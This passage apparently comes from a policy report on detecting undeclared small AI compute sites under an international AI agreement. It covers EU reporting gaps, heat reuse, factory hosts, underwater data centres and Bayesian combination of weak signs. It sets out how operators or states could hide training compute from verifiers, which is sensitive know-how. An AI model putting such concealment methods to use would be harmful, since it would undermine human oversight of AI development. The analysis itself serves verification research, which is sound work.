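The smallest site appears only in records that also cover restaurants and hotels. A 1 MW site in the EU should file a report that gives its energy use, so the reporting threshold matters far more to an inspector than the water rules. A 1 MW site in Georgia that cooled without evaporation might appear only in a building permit and its utility accounts.

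### Most eligible sites have not reported

Many operators don't report even when they are required to. By April 2026, only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those eligible, had reported to the EU, according to Schmidt and Joyner (2026) in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that only 80% of the reported data was "deemed to be accurate and reliable". Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* similarly says that about a third of operators submitted complete data, and that smaller data centres remain largely untracked.

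These figures imply about 2,100 eligible sites, of which nearly 1,400 hadn't reported. An inspector therefore can't treat a missing report as a sign of secret AI training. If ten of the 1,400 were undeclared AI sites, the inspector would have to visit 140 on average to find each one. The odds could be worse, because a site that nobody knows about may not be among the 1,400.

With better compliance, the scheme would help a search by ruling out the sites that report, even though the operator of an undeclared site would never file. If 95% of eligible sites reported, only about 100 would be missing, and a regulator could visit all of them.

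Accuracy is harder to ensure than compliance. The Commission must complete a review by the end of 2028, and Linklaters lists partial certification or auditing of reported data among the options. Until auditors check the meters, a report is the operator's own statement. An inspector can still compare it with the bill from the electricity supplier, a separate company with its own reasons to measure correctly.

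### Why operators want confidentiality

The EU's secrecy clause came from industry. Schmidt and Joyner report that the first draft of the 2024 regulation, from December 2023, said only that the data should be published in aggregated form. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording to class all information on individual sites as confidential. The final text adopted it almost word for word. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) also asked for leniency and "additional safeguards" in the first year of reporting.

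Operators say the figures are commercially sensitive. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. The argument has some merit. A competitor could tell from a building's annual energy use how full it is, and from changes between years how fast its owner is adding computers, which is also what a verifier wants to know.

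According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials also fear that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. Even with the figures kept secret, 64% of eligible sites don't report, but publication might well make the other 36% less forthcoming. Fines for not reporting would address the problem more directly than either secrecy or publication.

Legal scholars object mainly to the clause's blanket confidentiality. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam told Schmidt and Joyner that authorities should decide case by case which figures to keep confidential. Ten scholars said the clause could breach EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's duties under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

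The clause has already affected requests for data. In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep figures for individual sites confidential. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and met what they call a "wall of silence". In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

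Lighthouse Reports took the dispute to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee in September 2026. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. The new labelling regulation keeps the clause, according to WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), which urged members of the European Parliament to object to it.

A city may have figures for a data centre's water use but refuse to release them. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued the newspaper The Oregonian to keep Google's water use secret, arguing that it was a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

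An AI agreement could give its inspectors access to the site reports without making them public. Nuclear inspectors already routinely handle information that they may not publish. Fear of competitors would then be a weaker reason for operators to refuse. But if the reports are secret, neighbours and journalists can't compare the reported figures with what they see and hear, so even an inspector with full access loses that check.

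## Could heat reuse disguise a site's thermal output?

The EU's reporting form includes the amount of heat a site passes on because some operators pipe their waste heat to a factory next door or to a district heating network, which warms many buildings through underground pipes. Heat reuse would defeat several of the tests described so far. While a network takes all the heat, it goes to hundreds of radiators that would have been warm anyway, and the site's outdoor fans can stay off, silent and no warmer than the roof around them. No water evaporates and no plume forms.

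A 1 MW site could thus run at full power while its outdoor equipment looked idle, so cold fans don't prove that a building is empty. But someone would still have to take the heat in every season.

### The energy still has to balance

A heating network that receives 1 MW from a data centre needs 1 MW less from its own boilers. The town gives off no more heat than before, so no thermal image of the town would show the change. But the network would buy less fuel, and reusing the heat would not reduce the data centre's electricity use.

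It often draws more. Many district heating networks run at 70 °C or above, while the newest liquid-cooled chips return their coolant at about 55 °C and air-cooled halls produce much cooler water. A heat pump makes up the difference. It works like a chiller, but the operator wants its hot side. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses, and the heat delivered is the sum of the heat taken from the site and that electricity. Lifting 1 MW at a COP of 4 gives:

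heat delivered: 1 MW ÷ (1 − 1/4) ≈ 1.33 MW

electricity used: 1.33 − 1 = 0.33 MW

A dry cooler could have released the same megawatt outdoors with 0.02 to 0.04 MW of fan power. Using a heat pump to send the heat elsewhere instead removes a faint thermal trace but adds about 30% to the electrical load, which is easier to measure than the heat.

An inspector can also check whether a heat pump's claimed COP is possible. Thermodynamics limits it to the delivery temperature in kelvin divided by the temperature lift. For a lift from 30 to 75 °C, the limit is 348 ÷ 45, or about 7.7, so a COP of 8 is impossible. Real machines reach roughly half the limit, which makes a COP of 4 plausible. For a lift from 55 to 75 °C, the limit rises to about 17, so a site with warm-water cooling needs much less extra electricity.

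A heat pump makes it harder to estimate IT power from the electricity bill. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) describes a scenario for a university computing centre in Umeå, Sweden, in which a large heat pump raises PUE from 1.03 to 1.33. An inspector who didn't know about the pump and divided the site's total electricity by 1.03 would overestimate its IT power by 29%. If the heat network company owns the pump, the extra electricity may appear on that company's meter instead.

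### Summer

The Umeå campus needs heating for only about six months a year. Homes need hot water in summer but hardly any heating, so a network that can absorb a site's whole output in January may absorb little of it in July.

Suppose a 1 MW site supplies a network of 800 homes through a heat pump with a COP of 4. The homes each use an average of 14.5 megawatt-hours of heat a year, a fifth of it for hot water. Their average demand over the year almost equals the 1.33 MW the pump can deliver, but demand varies greatly from month to month. The table gives illustrative figures and assumes that the site can capture all its heat.

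| Month | Network demand | Heat delivered | Heat pump electricity | Heat left for outdoor coolers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.6 MW | 1.33 MW | 0.33 MW | None |
| April | 1.2 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.1 MW |
| July | 0.27 MW | 0.27 MW | 0.07 MW | 0.8 MW |

In July the site would need about 13 of the 16 dry-cooler fans that a megawatt requires, but an inspector who visited only in January would see none of the fans running.

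A data centre that sells its heat in winter would look like an office from the roof, so an inspector could no longer use cooling on winter nights to tell the two apart. The inspector could use electricity records instead, because the data centre would draw power day and night, and more of it in January than in July.

The summer argument is weaker on a large network, because a big city needs tens of megawatts for hot water even in July, and a small site could sell it all of its heat year-round. Zhang and colleagues also list uses that don't depend on cold weather, including desalination, water treatment and sorption refrigeration, which uses heat to produce cold. But a sorption chiller releases both the heat that drives it and the heat it removes from the rooms, so it needs more outdoor cooling than the site would without it. Generating electricity hardly helps either, because a generator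 running between 60 °C water and 15 °C air can convert at most 13.5% of the heat, and the site must still release the rest.

Even sites with a year-round customer for their heat normally keep enough outdoor coolers for their full load, because without them the chips would overheat within minutes if the customer's pump failed or its pipe leaked. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026), which studies how to schedule computing and heat recovery together, divides the recovered heat between a heat network, a generator and intentional release outdoors when reuse is impossible or not worthwhile. *Should Small-Scale Data Centers Participate in the Day-Ahead Electricity Market?* (2026) models a similar choice for a small data centre at EPFL, a Swiss university. At its assumed prices, selling heat to the network generally pays better than generating electricity, as long as the network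 needs the heat.

A photograph of the roof therefore still gives roughly the right upper limit on the site's power. Thermal cameras are best at supporting the inference that a computer is idle because its fan is cold, but heat reuse makes that inference less reliable.

### Installations that already do this

Meta said in 2020 that its data centre in Odense, Denmark, would supply up to 100,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year, enough for 6,900 homes. That averages 11.4 MW, about what a site with 10 MW of IT power gives off. In Mäntsälä, Finland, heat pumps take heat from the exhaust air of a data centre now run by Nebius and have covered around half of the town's district heating. The building cools itself with outside air, so any heat the pumps don't take leaves through its vents. Google announced in 2024 that its site in Hamina, also in Finland, would meet 80% of the local district heating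 network's annual demand. Seawater carries away the heat the network doesn't take.

The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is closer to the sizes considered here, drawing about 7 MW when running a standard benchmark. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), its liquid cooling system supplies heat to the town's heating network. The operators expected it to provide about a fifth of the area's district heat.

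Smaller projects use the heat inside a single building or campus. DENEFF's *Faktenpapier Rechenzentren* (2023), a fact sheet from a German energy-efficiency association, mentions a 28 kW data centre by the British company Deep Green that heats a swimming pool. A pool suits heat reuse better than a block of flats because it needs warmth all year. But a 1 MW site would need about 36 heat users of that size, and even a 0.1 MW site would need three or four.

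The French company Qarnot installs computers in residential buildings, where they serve as electric heaters. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* describes this arrangement as nearly 100% energy efficient, since the building uses almost all the heat. Outdoor coolers are unnecessary while the room needs heating, but in summer the computers must slow down to avoid overheating the flat. Each heater uses far less power than a 0.1 MW site.

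In Trondheim, Norway, a heat pump recovers heat from a data centre's cooling circuit and feeds it into a campus heating system. *Adaptive Demand-Driven Energy Management of PCM-Integrated District Heating Systems* (2026) explains that the campus then needs less heat from the city network. A verifier with the city's billing records might notice the drop, although new insulation or a mild winter would cause a similar one.

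All these projects are publicly known, but we can infer little from them about how easily an operator could keep one secret, because nobody can list the secret ones. They do show how many parties take part, since even the pool project involves a pool owner who knows where the heat comes from.

Heat reuse is also rare enough to attract attention. Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) cites an October 2025 report for the EU that found heat recovery at 8% of data centres. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article on German regulation, Burtscher (2026) says existing German sites reuse just under 3% of their energy. At most European sites, then, an inspector can expect nearly all the heat to be released on the premises.

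### What a heat sale puts on record

The buyer and the seller usually meter the heat where the pipe changes hands. A heat meter records the flow of water and its temperature on the way out and back:

heat = flow × 4.18 kJ/kg·°C × temperature difference

Water that arrives at 75 °C and returns at 45 °C delivers 1.33 MW at a flow of 10.6 kilograms per second. The seller loses money if the meter reads low and the buyer loses money if it reads high, so both have a reason to keep it accurate. That incentive is weaker where the heat is free, as Google said it would be at Hamina.

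An inspector can estimate the computers' heat output more precisely from the heat meter than from a water bill. Suppose a network received an average of 1.33 MW during a winter month when the site's outdoor coolers were off. At a COP of 4, the site supplied 1 MW of that. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of the ATLAS particle-physics experiment, says heat exchange systems can recapture 80% of the heat from computing. At that share, the computers gave off 1.25 MW. With a COP between 3 and 5 and a captured share between 70% and 95%, the result would range from 0.94 to 1.52 MW. The highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest, whereas the estimate from a month's water use varied nearly sixfold.

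Any heat the system doesn't capture would still leave the building through its air conditioning or walls. At 80% recovery, that would be 0.25 MW of the 1.25 MW. At a 10 MW site, it would be 2 MW, more than the total heat output of many small sites.

Operators' reports to the EU include the heat they hand over and their total energy use, and the European Commission divides the first by the second to get the energy reuse factor. Suppose a site reported using 11,000 megawatt-hours in a year, with a factor of 0.3. It would have passed on 3,300 megawatt-hours and released the other 7,700 itself, an average of 0.88 MW. If its outdoor equipment could remove only 0.3 MW, the reported figures would be inconsistent with the equipment. The rules count only heat that replaces energy needed elsewhere, so an operator can't claim reuse for heat it pipes off the site and discards.

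A heat network also requires paperwork before any heat flows. The parties sign a supply contract, contractors dig up streets to lay the pipe, and public money often covers part of the network's cost. In 2023, for example, the British government awarded £36 million to a planned network in west London that would take heat from data centres. A funder normally wants to know where the heat will come from and how much there will be.

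### Duties to reuse heat

According to SDIA, an alliance that promotes sustainable digital infrastructure, EU law requires data centres with a total rated energy input above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible. The threshold covers the whole site, so at a PUE of 1.2 it corresponds to 0.83 MW of IT power. A site above the threshold that sells no heat should therefore have a document explaining why.

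In Germany, sites that open from July 2026 must reuse at least 10% of their energy, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*. The minimum rises to 15% for sites that open from July 2027 and 20% for those that open from July 2028. Even a site that reused 20% would release most of its heat by other routes, so compliance alone would hide very little.

A bill to amend the German law keeps those shares but loosens the rules for meeting them. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) would let a site count heat used in its own offices. It would also allow a site to miss its target if it was connected to a heat network, if the network's operator failed to accept an offer of heat at cost within six months, or if no reasonable connection existed. Operators would have four years from opening to reach their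 target. Gleiss Lutz expects the lack of a suitable connection to be one of the most common reasons for exemption. Burtscher, writing in October, expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November.

The exemptions would still produce useful records. Anyone planning or substantially modernising a data centre with a nominal energy input above 1 MW would have to analyse the costs and benefits of reuse, including seasonal changes in local heat demand. Sites already using their heat in a network or in their own building would be exempt. A site that claimed an exemption because no connection was possible would also have to reserve space for heat-transfer equipment.

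The bill's public waste-heat platform could be even more useful. Operators above 1 MW would have to submit their address, annual heat, peak thermal output, average temperature and a profile of availability over the year. Unlike the EU's database, the platform would publish this information for each site, except for business secrets and security-sensitive details. DENEFF argues that buyers need this detail, since a heat network operator can't work out where to lay a pipe from a postcode alone.

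The platform would be a poor guide to undeclared sites, though. The bill lists no fine for failing to submit data to it, the required spot checks don't cover it, and operators could wait up to four years between updates. The existing German register also seems incomplete. By October it listed 319 data centres by name and 166 anonymously, out of about 2,000 that Burtscher says must report. The shortfall is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 2,000 includes sites from 100 kW, while the law's threshold is 300 kW. The bill includes the expected rise in that threshold to 500 kW of IT power (cloudmagazin, 2026).

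### A factory as host

Computing can be harder to detect at a factory than on a heat network because the same company may supply the electricity and use the heat. A plant might draw 50 MW, 15 MW as electricity and 35 MW as gas, with a load that normally varies by 10%, or 5 MW. That variation would hide a steady 1 MW of computing, and neither a satellite nor a drone could distinguish the computing heat from that of the plant's own stacks and coolers.

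Whether heat reuse could disguise a site's thermal output depends on where the heat goes. An audit has a better chance of detecting disguised heat because it can compare the plant's energy use with the amount of product it makes. The table assumes that the plant's production stays constant and that its gas boilers are 90% efficient.

| | Without computers | Computers' heat replaces gas | Computers' heat is thrown away |
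|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15 MW | 16 MW | 16 MW |
| Gas | 35 MW | 33.9 MW | 35 MW |
| Total | 50 MW | 49.9 MW | 51 MW |

If the plant uses the heat, total energy per tonne of product barely changes, so an auditor who checked only the total would find nothing. Electricity per tonne rises by 6.7% in both cases. If electricity per tonne normally varies at random by 3% from month to month, the error is about 0.9% in a yearly average and about 1.2% in a comparison of two years, so a 6.7% rise would stand out. The 2% rise in total energy in the last column would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

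A clear rise in electricity use wouldn't prove that the plant had installed computers. A new production line, an electric boiler or a change in the product mix could have the same effect. The auditor would have to follow the circuits to the equipment and check the submeters. The records might also begin after the computers arrived, leaving no earlier year for comparison. The auditor could then compare the plant with similar ones, but differences between plants are usually larger than 6.7%.

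Energy-management records could be of some help. The German bill would require companies using more than 23.6 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 2.7 MW, to have an energy or environmental management system covering at least 90% of their consumption. At a 50 MW plant, the system could leave out up to 5 MW, enough for several small sites.

It also matters whether the factory can use the heat. Water at 55 °C can dry timber or warm a greenhouse, but many industrial processes need steam at well over 100 °C. Large plants often have more lukewarm water than they can use. The German bill would require operators planning plants with an average energy input above 8 MW to analyse how to use their own waste heat. If such an analysis showed a surplus at 50 °C, an inspector should ask why the plant was taking in more heat.

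Small sites are easier to match with a heat user than large ones. NRW.Energy4Climate's *Abwärmenutzung aus Rechenzentren im Rheinischen Revier* (2026) examined eleven data centres planned in a German coal-mining region, with a combined connection capacity of almost 2,000 MW, and found that only a few were near large heat users. A single laundry or timber yard might use the heat from a 0.1 MW site. Small sites therefore have many possible hosts, few of which keep records as thorough as a 50 MW plant's.

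In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider it easier to hide a compute site in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, staff attract no attention, and construction reveals little. Their comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they add that such sites may be easier to detect once they are running.

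### If the host or the state helps to hide the site

Most of these checks assume that the parties have different interests. If the host knowingly takes part in concealment, its production figures, heat meter and supply contract no longer provide independent evidence. The verifier can still compare the host's account with records from its electricity and gas suppliers, equipment contractors and customers, who may not know that anything is being hidden and would have no reason to keep matching false records.

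A state that takes part in the concealment could also control the utilities, permit offices and inspectors. Some of the gaps it would need are already legal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) exempts defence sites from reporting. The German bill would keep security-sensitive entries out of the public part of the waste-heat platform and publish them only in regional totals.

A treaty verifier dealing with such a state would need the right to take its own readings, because an audit works only if the verifier can measure every significant flow of electricity, fuel, heat and product across the chosen boundary. Without access, the state's paperwork proves little, and the verifier must rely on images, chip sales records and people willing to talk. A refusal to allow meters would be suspicious but would not show what was inside, since states also protect military and commercial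 secrets.

### Releasing heat into the sea

The sea can absorb a site's heat year-round, without the operator having to find a customer for it. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use underwater data centres to evade an AI treaty. In existing designs, sealed steel capsules sit on the seabed, and cables from the shore supply power and data. Seawater cools the servers through a heat exchanger or the capsule's walls.

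The study concerns a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. Its estimate of the warming comes from dividing the heat by the amount of water that flows past:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × width × depth × current speed)

Teague and colleagues consider 200 MW of heat spread through seawater 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. A current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming to 0.3 °C, and coastal currents are usually faster. Sea-surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in some of the steadier ocean basins. Under the same assumptions, a 10 MW site would warm the water by 0.015 °C, which is less than the noise in Landsat's thermal detectors.

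These are rough averages. A narrow plume close to a capsule would be warmer, and an analyst comparing neighbouring patches in one image might be able to detect a difference smaller than the natural variation of a whole ocean basin. But the heat also mixes with colder water as it rises from about 35 metres down. Teague and colleagues add that HotSat-2 lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to correct sea-surface temperatures for water vapour, while satellites that have them produce much coarser images.

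Satellites can detect warm water when conditions are favourable. Researchers in South Korea tracked a warm plume for up to 100 kilometres from a nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW, but the plant released its water at the surface and in one place. Calm water would also help. Teague and colleagues calculate that releasing 150 MW of heat into a still lake would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

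Sound travels farther than heat. The transformers in an underwater cluster hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could detect a full cluster of 75 to 100 capsules, each 2 MW, from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A 10 MW site would have five capsules and be about 12 dB quieter, which reduces the range to roughly 1 to 3 kilometres by the study's formula for sound loss. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so detecting the hum would not identify its source. Listening so close to shore would also usually require entering the other state's territorial waters.

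Teague and colleagues consider construction more revealing. They count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can install the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for any that stop broadcasting. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which is a rough guide to who could make large pressure-resistant hulls. Satellites can monitor the shipyards.

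Maintenance could expose the cluster again after construction. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common repairs, such as reseating a network connector, have to be done by hand. The operator would have to raise a sealed capsule to make these repairs, or install a lot of spare equipment.

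Both signs are weaker for a small site. At Meta's rate, 1,000 H100s would be interrupted about once every two days, and an operator could work around many of these interruptions by leaving failed machines switched off. One or two capsules would need only a light cable and a short visit by a crane barge. The argument that construction reveals underwater sites is therefore strongest for the large cluster that Teague and colleagues studied.

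Companies have already built small underwater sites. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers at 240 kW on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% failed. The servers had no AI chips, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A Chinese facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, although part of it stands above the water. An undeclared underwater site of this size would be very hard to find by its heat, but its owner would still have to obtain the chips, build or buy the capsule, and connect it to a power supply on shore or at sea.

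## How much can an inspector conclude from several weak signs?

A row of fans, a hum at night and a high water bill can each be found at thousands of buildings that are not undeclared compute sites. An inspector who finds all three at one address has some evidence of an undeclared site, but how much they can conclude depends on how rare such sites are and whether a single innocent explanation could account for all three signs.

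### One test on 100,000 buildings

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, where a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of undeclared sites that a test flags, divided by the share of other buildings that it flags.

Suppose a region has 100,000 commercial buildings, ten of which contain undeclared AI sites, and a test flags 90% of those sites and 1% of the other buildings. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds that a random building contains a site are about 1 to 10,000, and a flag raises them to about 90 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.9%. The inspector would get nine real sites and about 1,000 false alarms.

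If an air-conditioning technician had already reported the building, and one in five such tips were right, the same result would raise the odds from 1:4 to 90:4, a probability of 96%.

The 1% is an assumption, and a real search might well produce more false alarms.

### Three signs with one explanation

Several weak signs can in principle provide as much evidence as one strong sign, because their likelihood ratios multiply. The percentages in this table are invented.

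| Sign | Undeclared sites that show it | Other buildings that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fans run on winter nights | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| More cooling equipment than the floor area explains | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Electricity use hardly changes between day and night | 90% | 9% | 10 |

Together the three signs have a likelihood ratio of 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120. A building with all three would have odds of about 1 to 9 of being a real site, or a 10% chance. The inspector would have a list of 50 buildings, five of them real sites, and could visit them all.

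The multiplication is valid only if the signs occur independently, and among ordinary buildings they don't. A cold store needs constant cooling, so it tends to show all three. If 2,000 of the 100,000 buildings are cold stores, telephone exchanges and similar facilities, and 80% of them show every sign, the list contains 1,600 false positives instead of 45. Only 0.3% of the buildings on it would be undeclared AI sites, a lower share than with the single test.

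Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and electricity records are independent, so combining them narrows the list more than either does alone. This is right for a building that looks ordinary but draws a lot of power. But an inspector can still mistake a cold store for a compute site in both sources, even though they measure different things.

The inspector therefore needs evidence that distinguishes computers from other things that need constant cooling. A purchase record for a coolant distribution unit would do this, since a cold store has no use for one. If half of the undeclared sites had such a record, but only one in 1,000 cold stores and similar buildings did, the list would shrink to two or three undeclared sites and one or two other buildings.

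Missing signs are also evidence, but they too may share a cause. If the three signs were independent, finding none of them would reduce a 50% suspicion to under 1%. But a site that shares a large building with offices could show none of them, because the rest of the building hides both its cooling equipment and its electricity use.

### Matching the evidence to the cooling system

A checklist that requires the same signs at every site would miss many sites, because a site that uses little water still needs fans, and one with less fan area may need water. A cooling tower needs only about a quarter of the airflow of dry cooling equipment, but it needs a steady supply of water.

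| How heat leaves | Most useful evidence | What an inspector should not read as inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fan count, thermal images at night | A tiny water bill; silence on a cool night |
| Air-cooled chiller | Fan count, noise, refrigerant log | A tiny water bill |
| Cooling tower | Make-up and blowdown meters, tower register | Few fans; a faint thermal image; no plume in warm weather |
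| Outside air | Wall openings, sound recordings in different weather | A roof with no equipment |
| Heat reuse | Heat meter, supply contract | Cold fans in winter |

Metered electricity is useful in every row, provided the meter covers the whole site, including any power generated there.

If one small site in ten had a cooling tower, an inspector searching water records could find at most a tenth of the sites. Requiring both heavy water use and a large fan array would find even fewer. Flagging buildings with either sign would find more sites but also raise more false alarms. Two tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would together flag nearly 2% of ordinary buildings.

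An inspector at a site already under suspicion can add up the heat instead of counting signs. Suppose the electricity meter shows an average of 1.2 MW, the fans remove 0.5 MW of heat, and the tower removes 0.3 MW, judging by its water meters. The remaining 0.4 MW must leave by another route, perhaps a pipe to a neighbour, unless one of the measurements is wrong.

### A hundred sites

An operator who divides a training run among many sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have the same chance *p* of finding each of *n* sites, and the sites are independent, then:

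chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance for each of 100 sites, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

| Chance of finding each site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

"Finding" here means that somebody has confirmed the site, not just that a test has flagged the building.

Dividing a run among ten times as many sites lowers the risk of discovery only if the chance of finding each site falls by more than about a factor of ten. This is plausible for heat detection, since satellites can find most 10 MW sites but are unlikely to find 0.1 MW ones. The chance that somebody talks may fall less steeply, because even a small site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment. Rahman (2026) makes this argument in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* He expects a network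 of hundreds of sites to need many more workers than one big data centre, any of whom could report the operation.

Rahman also points out that the risk of discovery builds up over time. If each of the 100 sites had the 2% chance of being found every year, the chance of finding at least one within two years would be 98%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 18%.

Assuming independence can make a combined probability too high or too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method works well, in which case it has a 10% chance of finding each site. There is an 80% chance that it can't find any, perhaps because all the sites occupy the same kind of building. The average chance per site is still 2%, but the chance of finding at least one drops from 87% to 20%.

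The way inspectors organise a search can have the opposite effect. If each of 100 districts contains one site and inspectors thoroughly search two districts, every site has a 2% chance of discovery, but the inspectors are certain to find two sites.

Shared staff also make discovery more likely. Suppose five people handle purchasing for the whole network, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 23%. If each of the 100 sites also has a 0.1% chance of being found, the overall chance of discovery is 30%, compared with 10% from the sites alone.

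### What one discovery proves

If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each of 100 sites, they will find two on average, leaving 98 running. Rahman warns that some newer training methods allow training to continue after individual sites are lost. He therefore recommends coordinated inspections of a suspected network instead of inspecting one site at a time.

A discovered site may not belong to a secret network. Suppose 500 unrelated companies have each failed to declare one site, through ignorance or late paperwork, while a secret network has 100 sites. If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each site, they would expect to find ten of the companies' sites and two of the network's, so one discovery in six would belong to the network. The European reporting figures suggest that careless operators could easily be this common.

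Even if the site holds AI chips, they may be used only to answer users' questions. Rahman says a regulator who has found one site might still be unable to prove that it is part of a distributed training run. But he also expects that a physical inspection of one site could produce evidence that exposes the rest. Unlike heat measurements, purchase orders and maintenance contracts, for instance, could lead to other addresses.

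### Where the authors disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement about the value of remote sensing among the main proposals for verifying AI agreements comes from differences in the size of site they cover.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the paper that called infrared imaging "particularly promising", is mostly about large facilities. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that remote methods have important limitations when the computing is spread over several smaller sites. They recommend combining methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another. But the methods may share the same weakness, as the cold-store example shows.

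Scher and Thiergart's "high" feasibility rating for thermal satellites in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is also weaker than it sounds. It means that they know of no major technological hurdle, not that the method would find most sites. They assume strong political will and have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. In an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", they argue that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes.

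Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification do. Inspectors can individually monitor the chips they already know about, and new chips come from a very concentrated industry. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the verifier kept track of every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for those made before the agreement. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that most research should go into detecting hidden chips, since progress there may be harder than on the other problems.

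Rahman calls the smallest sites, those with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, undetectable by thermal and electrical means. Sixteen H100s would draw about 28 kilowatts including overheads, and the same capacity in Nvidia's newest chips would draw only about 4.5 kilowatts, comparable to a couple of kitchen ovens. He is surely right that nobody could find such a site by its heat, but these sites are well below 0.1 MW, the lower limit for the small sites considered here.

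Rahman relies on chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections instead of heat. He rates registries that verify each chip's location, and whistleblower programmes, as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups. He rates the registries as medium against states, and whistleblower programmes as low because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. He rates inspections as medium against both states and non-state groups. These ratings are judgements, and they aren't entirely independent of Scher and Thiergart's, because Rahman works at the same institute as Scher and thanks him for extensive feedback.

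*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' information and inspections for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. They add that trying to do so might alert a whistleblower or an intelligence agency.

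If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. However, the whistleblower, interview and intelligence layers could all fail if the operator relied on a few loyal people. If those three always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would be 6.3%. The layers that depend on hardware are also partly hypothetical, since Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

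### Lower thresholds and supplier records

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a registry could cover every data centre above 1 MW, which they expect would include thousands to tens of thousands of sites. A threshold of 0.1 MW would cover 10,000 to 30,000 sites. If each report took 20 hours, 20,000 operators would spend 400,000 hours a year on reporting, the work of about 235 full-time employees.

The industry could afford that, but much of the work would fall on companies with no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to other computing, although the share has probably fallen since. A lower threshold would achieve little without better compliance. If 20,000 sites were covered and only 36% reported, which is the EU's rate, 12,800 would still be missing.

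A registration threshold based on chips would burden ordinary businesses less than one based on power draw. Rahman proposes that operators register any cluster with more computing power or more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s, which would exempt workstations and single standard AI servers. A power-draw threshold low enough to cover the same clusters would also cover restaurant kitchens. Reports on energy and cooling would instead be used to check the registered sites.

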